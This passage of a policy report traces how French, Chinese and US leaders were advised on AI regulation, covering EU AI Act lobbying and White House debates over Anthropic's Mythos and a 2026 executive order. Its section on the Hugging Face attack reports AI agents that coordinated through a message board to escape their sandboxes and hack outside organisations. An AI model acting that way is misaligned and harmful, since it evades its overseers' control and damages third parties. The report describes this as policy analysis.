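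France set out that position with Germany and Italy in a joint paper in November 2023. Reuters saw the paper, and the Inquirer ran its report as *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). The three governments wanted the Act to regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such". Developers of large models would follow compulsory codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's capabilities and limits. Breaking a code would carry no penalties at first, though governments could introduce them later.

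The clearest evidence of lobbying behind this paper comes from Germany. Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should cover applications but not models. In France, there is good evidence of access and a matching outcome, but no published draft connects O's words to the government's. In her September announcement, Borne had also spoken of adapting regulation to different sectors, so regulating uses may already have been French policy.

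### The conflict of interest and O's reply

PYMNTS's *French Senators Criticize Government's Role in EU AI Act Negotiations Amidst Allegations* (2023) reported that on 20 December 2023 the centrist senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that O and Mistral had influenced its position in order to weaken the Act. Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, replied that the government had listened to everyone and considered only the general interest. He added that France's ethics authority for public officials was responsible for preventing conflicts of interest among former ministers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government or to own shares in technology companies. The group also cited reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million.

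The campaigners also wrote that O's views had been completely different in 2022, when he was still in office and told a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." O responded under oath at a parliamentary inquiry on 13 May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). He told Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, that his positions had not changed "one iota". He said he had always supported rules on risky uses and still wanted strict ones for AI products aimed at children, though he now ran a company that sold such products. He objected to rules based on the computing power used to train a model because he thought they burdened small firms whose products might be harmless. Borrowing a comparison from Luc Julia, another member of Borne's committee, he said the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people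 with them. Chatelain replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike.

This view is coherent and could be consistent with the 2022 remark, which predates ChatGPT. His dates are less convincing. He told the inquiry that the provisions he opposed had entered the text in September 2023, but Parliament had voted for duties on such models in June, the month of his open letter. Even a sincere belief would not answer the complaint that a shareholder may have had privileged access to former colleagues on a law that affected his company.

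Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, weakened the argument about European sovereignty. Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the talks had taken "some months of work", and Bertuzzi (2024) pointed out in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act for looser rules* that Mistral had been lobbying against the Act during that period.

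### What the final law kept

Negotiators reached their deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. Corporate Europe Observatory considered it a major victory for the companies because the deal dropped most of the binding duties Parliament had sought, including checks on fundamental rights. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable".

But the three governments did not get what they had asked for. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of the training data, with some relief for open-source models. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order, must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Codes of practice survived as a way to show compliance, but the duties behind them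 are binding and the Commission can impose fines. The law therefore regulates the technology as well as its uses, which is why O was still complaining about it in 2026. He told the inquiry that developers above the threshold need authorisation, but the Act only requires them to notify the Commission.

O blamed these provisions on what he called Elon Musk's letter about the systemic risks of AI, which he said had woken the Commission up. He presumably meant the public letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in training the largest models. If he is right, the letter influenced the Commission while the French government was trying to soften the response.

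### Danger or competitiveness

In both countries, the best documented advice near the leader coincided with an emphasis on national competitiveness. The French case is clearer because the founders who dined with Macron had companies to build and the government already wanted France to lead in AI. In the Chinese case, the lectures are secret, and Gao or Zheng may have spoken at length about danger, but Xi's speeches were mostly about catching up. American officials made equal use of the fear of losing to a rival, pointing to China.

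Xi did, however, take the danger into account. Yao, Xue and their colleagues held respected posts in state institutions and presented safety as a way for China to gain influence abroad, so leaders could endorse their concern without slowing any Chinese company. The accounts of the French dispute describe no informal group that pressed Macron on frontier risk. According to Singer and colleagues, when France announced its counterpart to the safety institutes in January 2025, it did not mention that advanced systems might be hard to control. By then, Chinese officials had spent more than three years asking for AI to stay under human control, though they had not required Chinese developers to prove that it would.

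## Washington from January 2025 to May 2026: a new model alarms officials and an order is dropped

In 2025 Donald Trump's advisers on AI worried mainly about losing to China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the podcast *All-In*, became the White House's "AI and crypto czar". According to Fortune (2025), he and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, were behind the AI Action Plan published that July. Michael Kratsios ran OSTP, the science office that Arati Prabhakar had led under Biden.

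These men thought people who warned of extreme risks were exaggerating, or wanted rules that would hurt their competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, collects some of their statements. Sacks spoke of a "doomer industrial complex", "doomer" being a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. Kratsios complained that international efforts to govern AI kept up an atmosphere of fear. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

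In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the *Wall Street Journal* report *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), Sacks and other advisers pressed Congress to suspend state AI laws, and Vance acted as go-between with Trump supporters who opposed the idea. Congress did not pass the suspension, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order against state rules instead.

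Sacks did this work as a special government employee, which let him keep his venture firm. The Office of Government Ethics made the firm sell some but not all of its AI holdings. The *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times lists stakes in many AI start-ups and in Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Unnamed sources told the reporters that some officials had privately researched whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation, but the article does not say they found anything. His holdings are a reason to examine his arguments closely, though he could have held the same views without them. In March 2026 he left the post and became co-chair of PCAST, the formal advisory council.

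There were few signs of concern about frontier risk in 2025, and the clearest came from Vance. In May he told Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues had published the month before. In the scenario, AI companies hand their research over to AI systems, which build successors that people cannot control, and in one of its two endings the machines wipe out humanity. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo about the forecast a week earlier (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025). Vance said he worried about such things. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

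*AI #117*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, called Vance's thoughts on AI "remarkably good". An essay had reached the vice president within weeks, but there is no sign that it affected policy. In July, Vance told a cheering audience at the launch of the Action Plan, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders."

### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software before others had similar tools. Anthropic called this Project Glasswing.

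Almost every large program contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider read private data or take control of the machine. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. Finding a serious vulnerability in a well-tested program can take an expert weeks. Writing the exploit is often harder, because modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of defence, so the attacker has to combine a few small flaws into one attack. Mythos could do both with little human help. Anthropic claimed that the model could, when asked, find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

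The company's security team said Mythos had broken a browser's defences so that a hacker's website could read data from another site the victim was using, such as a bank's (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026)). According to TheWrap, the model also found flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers.

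Officials already knew that hackers could break into banks and power companies. But skilled hackers are scarce, and a small water company had some protection because few of them would bother to attack it. A model that supplies the skill cheaply removes much of that protection. Software makers can use the same model to find and fix flaws, but a hospital or town council may take months to install the updates, so it made sense to give defenders a head start. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected other companies to have comparable systems within months, and Chinese models with these abilities, which anyone could download, to follow a year to eighteen months later.

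Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy, since a company gains attention by calling its product too dangerous to sell. Britain's AISI tested the model independently and found it a "step up" from earlier ones. It also reported that Mythos could exploit systems with weak security, a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Even Sacks, a frequent critic of the company, took the warning seriously. He explained on his podcast that as a model gets better at writing code, it also gets better at finding bugs and combining them into an attack. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that this time the danger was "more on the real side". This admission weakened his general case against regulation, so it is good evidence that the alarm did not come only from people who had always wanted more rules.

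### The alarm in April

Anthropic briefed senior officials before it announced the model, a source close to the matter told Reuters, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the government. The company and the government were in court at the time. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use them in fully autonomous weapons or to watch Americans. In February, Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

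The timing of Vance's first reaction is uncertain. Ramkumar and colleagues, relying on unnamed sources, write that a White House briefing helped alarm him and that he then held a conference call in April with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Pichai and Nadella. He told them that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could not defend themselves against such models, and that "we all need to work together on this." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also took part. CNBC also reported a call. *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026), a Reuters summary of CNBC's report, dates that call to a week before Mythos's release, which would be about 31 March. CNBC's list of participants omitted Musk but included the heads of the security companies Palo Alto Networks and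 CrowdStrike.

TheWrap puts Vance's call in the same week as the news that unauthorised users had got into Mythos through a contractor, which would be after the release. There may have been two calls, although the *Journal* describes the one it reported as rare. Two news organisations independently reported that Vance questioned the companies about AI and cyberattacks. Only the *Journal* independently reported that a briefing had alarmed him; TheWrap seems to repeat this from other coverage. If CNBC's date is right, Anthropic's private warnings had worried him before the public knew the model existed.

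The meeting with the banks is much better documented. Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, invited the heads of the largest American banks at short notice to a meeting at the Treasury on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement (Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026)). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another event. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, but Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not. Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg first reported the meeting from unnamed sources, Reuters confirmed it with two sources of its own, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, acknowledged it on Fox News.

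Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence meant that the concern was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the quarrel with Anthropic. Hassett said the company had agreed to hold back the public release until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts may be accurate, since Anthropic could have already decided to wait and then agreed when officials asked it to.

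A senior official later told the *Journal* that Mythos had been a "red flashing light" inside the administration and had led to days of round-the-clock calls. This is one person's recollection about five months later, but the rest of the record makes it plausible.

On 17 April a White House official told the Associated Press that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, planned to meet Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as Axios had already reported. Less than two months earlier, Trump had written that his administration would not do business with Anthropic again. Ramkumar and colleagues wrote in May that Amodei had met both Wiles and Bessent during April, and that the conversations had helped the two sides start resolving their feud. Wiles, who controlled access to the president, was now hearing the warning from Amodei himself.

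The White House soon put Cairncross in charge of the response to Mythos and asked Anthropic not to let more companies use the model. Platformer reported that Anthropic had wanted to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and that the government objected because it was concerned about security and about whether the company had enough computing power left to serve federal customers. Anthropic said it did. The White House had no legal power to stop the expansion. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects secret government networks, was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products, despite the Pentagon's label.

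It is less clear that Trump had changed his mind. He had voiced some support for a "kill switch", according to *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026), a statement from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Trump's aides had persuaded one another that the danger was serious, but nothing on the public record from April shows him asking for an order.

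### From a working group to a draft order

On 4 May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering an executive order to set up a working group of technology executives and officials, which would design a way for the government to oversee new models. The options included a formal review before release, perhaps similar to Britain's. Some officials wanted the government to see each model first without being able to block it. White House staff had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably have applied to the group if the executives had become full members.

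Cairncross's office was also discussing a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. One of two unnamed sources told Axios that work on the plan had started before Mythos came out (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). As Kingdon's theory would predict, a proposal was already in circulation when the alarm made people listen. But the proposals changed from week to week, and no single official was responsible for getting agreement on one.

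On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI early access to their models. CAISI removed the announcement from its website within days. A source told Axios that staff had been instructed to remove the page without being told why (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*). On 6 May Hassett said on Fox Business that future AI models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine, usually after years of trials. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that opposes heavy regulation, said that copying this approach would upend the president's growth policy.

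Wiles responded on X that evening, writing that America's innovators, "not bureaucracy", would lead the safe deployment of the technology, and that the president was not in the business of picking winners and losers. Sacks also played down the idea. Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". After his retraction, no senior official was defending compulsory approval. Wiles's post also makes it hard to portray her as a convert to strict regulation, and the order she later supported was voluntary.

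Axios described the remaining dispute as one between economic and technology officials, who feared delays to new products, and security officials, who feared a major cyberattack. That is roughly right, though Bessent, who ran the Treasury, was among those most worried about an attack because he would have to deal with any bank run it caused. Officials also disagreed about who should test models. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep doing it, and the intelligence agencies wanted the work for themselves, according to a *Washington Post* report that Kahn (2026) cites in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. CAISI already had agreements with the companies, but its staff did not always have the classified information or hacking expertise needed to judge a model like Mythos. The NSA had both, but its work is secret, so companies and the public could not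 easily check its judgments.

These negotiations produced a text called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft, most of which concerned the government's own defences. The draft told the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to strengthen civilian networks and the personnel office to hire more specialists. It also called for a clearinghouse under the Treasury, where companies could share newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury should run this when it had no obvious expertise. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the reason may be Bessent's large part in the response to Mythos.

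Section 3 set out three steps for new models. First, the NSA would lead a secret process for measuring dangerous abilities and deciding how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Second, a developer could ask the government whether its next model qualified. Third, if it did, the developer could give the government and chosen "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before release, so that they could find and repair the weaknesses the model exposed. Companies could decline to take part, and the section stated that nothing in it authorised the government to require a licence or permission to release a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein's account does not mention the working group the *Times* had described, so the drafters may have dropped it.

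### The call on 21 May

On Tuesday 19 May Cairncross's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the start-up Reflection AI, banks, chipmakers and others. The Information reported that Trump might sign the order that Thursday. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated that they favoured a voluntary system. Other companies objected to the timetable, and industry officials asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14.

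Kratsios, Cairncross and Will Scharf, who as staff secretary handles the papers the president signs, also went through the order with Sacks that week. Sacks pushed for a shorter window but told them he could accept the text. This account comes from *Silicon override* (2026), a republished *Washington Post* report based on unnamed sources. A senior White House official gave *Politico* a similar account, saying that colleagues believed Sacks would support the order (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026, *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*).

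That official said Sacks began to raise concerns on Wednesday night, then called the president on Thursday morning "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, while some executives were on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

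*Politico*, *The Washington Post* and Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) all reported that Sacks had spoken to Trump before the cancellation. Their sources were all anonymous, some may have been the same people, and at least one was on the losing side. Sacks did not answer *Politico*'s request for comment. On this evidence the call almost certainly took place, but the word "derailed" came from a hostile source.

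The parts played by Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are more doubtful. Axios reported that both men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied influencing the decision. He wrote that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what was in the order. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump afterwards, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order*, an AFP report published by The Standard. *The Washington Post* reported that calls from the two men helped persuade Trump not to sign, but one of its sources placed those calls on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had told reporters that he would not sign. A call that afternoon could not have caused the cancellation, though it could have discouraged him from changing his mind again.

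### Sacks's reasons and the replies

Sacks accepted that models like Mythos could be used for attacks and that the country should improve its defences, but he objected to reviewing models before release. On his podcast in May he called this "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and OpenAI were already keeping their most dangerous models from the public. He also told Trump that the companies were cooperating without an order. On Fox Business he said the real threat would come from Chinese and other foreign models, which he expected to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. Since an American review would not slow those models, he thought the government should use the time to strengthen its systems, which the draft order would also have done.

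The race with China was central to his case. In June he put America's lead at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If that estimate is right, a 90-day delay would use up between a third and a half of the lead. A company would lose the full 90 days only if it had finished its own tests and had nothing left to do but wait. The order said "up to" 90 days, and a company could refuse. Some officials replied that China was a reason for the review, because without it Chinese hackers could use a new American model to attack the United States before anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

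Sacks also told Trump that the order would hold up small updates, which companies release every few weeks. The officials who had drafted it answered that small updates would not have to wait. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but thought the general worry about CAISI's capacity was reasonable. They cited Chilson's observation that companies had recently released six models in three months, and doubted whether CAISI had enough staff to handle that many.

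Sacks argued that the voluntary system would become compulsory in practice. A company that declined a review might face angry officials, nervous customers or trouble with government contracts, and a later administration could turn the existing procedure into a legal requirement. He thought that "doomers" were using Mythos to build something permanent in Washington. White House officials replied that the order had a clause ruling out licensing and would not bind a future president anyway. The second reply does not fully answer Sacks, because a president who wanted compulsory reviews could introduce them more easily if the tests, staff and secret thresholds already existed.

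The treatment of Mythos gave Sacks some support. The White House had just stopped Anthropic from expanding access to the model, although it had no legal power to do so, which suggests that a polite government request can work much like a licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that officials would go on influencing releases whether or not Trump signed, and that dropping the order left this to private pressure, with no published rules. Kahn noted that the White House had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although tests by OpenAI and Britain's AISI found it almost as capable as Mythos. The order's supporters seem to have been right on this point, since an informal procedure was already operating even though opponents could block a formal one.

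### Whether the call decided it

Trump may not have needed much persuading. One of Axios's sources said the main reason the order was dropped was that the president "just hates regulation". In June, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) repeated that he had not been keen on the May text. His remark about leading China matched what Sacks had told him, but Trump had been saying similar things for more than a year.

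Four people told *Politico* that the delay was also partly due to poor expected attendance at the ceremony. Several chief executives could not come at such short notice, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta planned to send less senior people. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the same explanation to some of its four sources. Poor attendance could explain a new date, but not why Trump publicly criticised the order's content.

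Donations do not easily explain the cancellation either. Musk and Sacks were important Republican donors, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife had given $25 million to Trump's side by September, and OpenAI had supported the outlines of the order. Trump's voters mostly favoured regulation. That week Steve Bannon, his former strategist, and more than 60 other supporters had signed a letter asking him to require tests and government approval for powerful models. In a poll published the day after the cancellation, 79 per cent of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll, and answers about unfamiliar policies depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Kahn also mentions many polls in which most Republicans feared AI's effects on jobs, education and children's mental health, though such fears are not the same as support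 for testing models.

Most likely, Trump was already reluctant, and Sacks gave him an argument and the reassurance that people he respected in the industry agreed with it. Without the call he might well have signed, since the staff had finished the text and sent out the invitations. The officials who wanted the order had weeks of meetings, the chief of staff's support and the agreement of two leading AI companies. Sacks had no post in the chain that prepared the order, but he could speak to the president last. George had worried about this kind of inequality, and the drafters had made it worse by treating Sacks's consent on Tuesday or Wednesday as final.

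Wiles and Bessent were caught off guard and unhappy, according to the *Journal*. By the end of May, two senior officials had told *Politico* that the West Wing had three camps, of which Sacks's wanted the lightest rules (TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026)). On 2 June Trump signed a narrower order with a 30-day review period. Sacks called the period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)).

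## The daily meetings of Trump's senior aides, June to September 2026

For months after Trump dropped the order on frontier models on 21 May, Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and other senior officials met almost every day to discuss the dangers of AI and possible safeguards. They also tried to persuade the president to take a more active role. Josh Dawsey and Amrith Ramkumar described the meetings in the *Wall Street Journal* in September, citing unnamed people familiar with them, and the Hindustan Times republished the article. None of the published accounts mentions a charter, a membership list or an announcement, so this is the closest American case to an informal advisory group.

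That article is the only source for the claim that they met almost daily. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* says that Wiles and Bessent started the meetings after Sacks got the order dropped, but it was retelling the *Journal*, which reports only that the meetings took place in the months after the dispute. Other reporters also found the same people on the same side. Bloomberg's sources, in an article carried by The Straits Times, named Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials who wanted stronger protections. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s going to be fine’*, a senior industry source also considered Bessent and Cairncross's office the most worried, but added that "most of the administration is accelerationist", meaning in favour of faster development.

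The officials probably began to meet so often because they had lost the order, but they were already worried before then. According to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told a House committee in mid-September that the Treasury had started consulting large banks about AI in March, and that the administration had spent six months on a framework for encouraging innovation safely.

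### Who took part and what they studied

The three people who pushed hardest had different reasons. Bessent feared that AI-assisted hackers could seriously damage the banks. Cairncross was responsible for national cyber policy and kept in touch with security experts whom Mythos had alarmed. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Wiles, a political strategist, did not usually work on AI day to day, but she took Bessent's concern about the financial system seriously. Eastland and Cook write in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, a July Bloomberg report, that she usually joins a policy debate only when it carries a political risk for the president and needs a lot of coordination. AI met both conditions in an election year, so her attendance doesn't show that she shared the fears of researchers who expected a catastrophe.

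Axios reported that by mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Even so, they seem to have been competing to lead the response as the daily meetings began, though both were among the main supporters of oversight.

Besides the banks, the officials looked at how foreign states or rogue developers might use AI to damage local water and power companies, a risk that also worried Vance. The NSA and the CIA took part in some of these assessments. Senior health department officials sometimes attended when the discussions expanded to biological weapons. The *Journal* article in the Hindustan Times does not report what the agencies or the health officials told the others, so it is unclear whether they supplied evidence of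 a specific threat or only general expertise.

Some aides learned about AI on the job by asking people in the industry how it worked. White House officials also held regular calls with Sam Altman of OpenAI and with executives at Anthropic. This was a quick way to learn, since the companies knew more than anyone else about their unreleased models. But the executives also had views on what the government should do, and an aide new to the subject would struggle to notice what they left out. Sunak's government had partly avoided this problem in 2023 by hiring its own researchers.

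Nobody has reported who prepared the material for the meetings. Cairncross and the head of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, were both holding technical meetings in Washington in June, and either office could have supplied papers. Some White House staff who might have written them were leaving. Axios reported that Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June and that Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was going too. It described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as the person continuing Sacks and Krishnan's work, so opponents of regulation still had an ally on the staff.

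### The order of 2 June

The clearest success came before most of the meetings. Wiles and Bessent urged Trump to sign a reduced version of the order, and he did so on 2 June, this time without a ceremony, twelve days after cancelling the first version.

Most of Executive Order 14409 concerns defence against hackers (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies had 30 days to prioritise protecting military and civilian networks. By the same deadline, they had to issue guidance to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate, and the Treasury had to set up the clearinghouse proposed in the May draft. The attorney general also had to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

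Section 3 kept the draft's secret NSA tests and voluntary reviews, and gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set them up. A developer could now give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to "other trusted partners". PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) described this as vetting for up to a month before public release. Under the order, however, the access period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer.

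People who had seen the drafts disagreed about how much Trump's objections had changed the order. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as nearly identical to the one leaked in May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The final order shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, and it listed the commerce secretary among the people to consult, whereas the draft had named the head of NIST but not the secretary. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and Vance's former counsel, thought Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

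At a Senate hearing the next day, Bessent denied that the order had become weaker. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), he said the only change was a shorter deadline for creating the clearinghouse, although BGR's comparison shows that the cut from 90 days to 30 applied to the review of models. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, answered that he had seen a draft "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bloomberg's sources also said early versions would have compelled companies to share models before release. Warner and Cooksey could both be right if officials had dropped that requirement during the spring negotiations. In that case, Sacks's call weakened the policy less than those negotiations did. Its main effect was to cut 60 days from a review that companies could already refuse.

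The order is also narrow. Its tests measure hacking ability, and it does not call for checks on whether a model could help make a biological weapon or might escape human control. It has no budget of its own, though it directs officials to look for existing grants. The review does not cover open models, which anyone can download and adapt, as Sanger and Volz pointed out in the *New York Times* article "As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers".

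The order still counts as the third level of influence, a changed decision, because Trump refused to sign on 21 May but signed within two weeks. Much of the credit for that belongs to Wiles and Bessent, and less to the daily meetings, since staff had written nearly all of the text before the cancellation.

Officials then carried out at least part of it. In mid-September Bessent told the House committee about Project Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse, and said that federal agencies had been examining AI models for more than five months. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials had designed the review framework over the summer and that its details were classified. But around the same time, an administration official told Bloomberg that Trump's advisers were still developing the framework with the industry. If that is right, they were about six weeks past the August deadline. The secrecy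 also prevents outsiders from checking how many models the government has reviewed or what it found.

### How voluntary the reviews were

On 9 June, a week after the signing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a consumer model related to Mythos. By that Friday the company had taken it offline. Schneider (2026) reported in *Emergency Pod* that the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to the model. The cause was apparently concern about a jailbreak (a way round a model's safety rules) and a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon.

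Bessent was Amazon's point of contact, according to Axios. An administration official told Bloomberg that Bessent pressed Anthropic to take the models down voluntarily before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls. Lutnick lifted the controls in early July.

The controls came from Lutnick's powers over exports, not from the order, but they changed how companies understood the order. According to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times, Anthropic and OpenAI treated the president's order as mandatory from then on. OpenAI also made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Eastland and Cook report that both companies considered the government's actions excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

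Companies were therefore accepting more oversight than the president had approved, which is roughly what Bessent and Cairncross wanted. But the pressure had come from Lutnick, who wanted Washington to stay out of the industry's way, according to *The Atlantic* as summarised in Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026). The episode also strengthened Sacks's argument in May that a voluntary system would become compulsory in practice.

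### What the Hugging Face attack changed

In July, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and other software for developers. The attackers were AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some used models that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI had confined the agents to sandboxes, which are closed testing environments. Its researchers did not notice at the time, but its staff later said that the agents had communicated through a message board and worked together to escape and hack other organisations.

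Until then, officials had worried mostly about what criminals or foreign states might do with a powerful model. According to the *Journal* article in the Hindustan Times, the attack by hundreds of coordinated agents made them fear models that nobody controlled. According to Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarised a report in *The New York Times*, some who had once supported unregulated growth also quietly admitted that scenarios they used to laugh at, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and dangerous uses of biology, no longer seemed far-fetched. This suggests that the concern had spread beyond the people in the daily meetings, though the testimony is anonymous and second-hand.

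The June order offered little protection against another attack of this kind. Its reviews begin when a developer is almost ready to share a model with outsiders, but at least some of the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in use only inside OpenAI. A remedy would have had to cover the company's own testing, and Trump had approved no such measure by mid-September.

### The regulator that stalled

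Bessent's most ambitious proposal was an independent regulator for AI models. He helped develop a plan based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. The firms fund FINRA, which is not formally part of the government but gets its authority from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The AI regulator would also have reported to the SEC, and technology companies and Wall Street would have helped set its standards. By mid-July Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it, according to one of the people who spoke to Eastland and Cook.

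The same week, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a similar proposal, which he had also been pressing on White House officials. In his version, a board of independent technical experts would review models, and industry would pay for the specialists and the computing power. The board would work with government agencies and national laboratories to design tests for cyber and biological dangers. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the proposal. On 23 July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

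In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Musk each told Trump that they preferred the existing light-touch approach. They were concerned about who would run the proposed regulator, and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Musk's objection is surprising after his praise in July, and the published accounts do not explain it. Trump did not agree to set up the regulator, which frustrated some people in the White House.

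The *Journal*'s sources say that the three men stalled the plan. The order of events fits that account but doesn't prove it, because Bloomberg's sources said in September that the proposal had never got past the drafting stage. Eastland and Cook also noted that nobody had settled how to fund the new agency or what part the SEC would play in overseeing unlisted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump may have refused a plan that was not ready, and the three executives may have made it easier to refuse. Either way, the group brought its proposal to the president's attention but did not change his decision.

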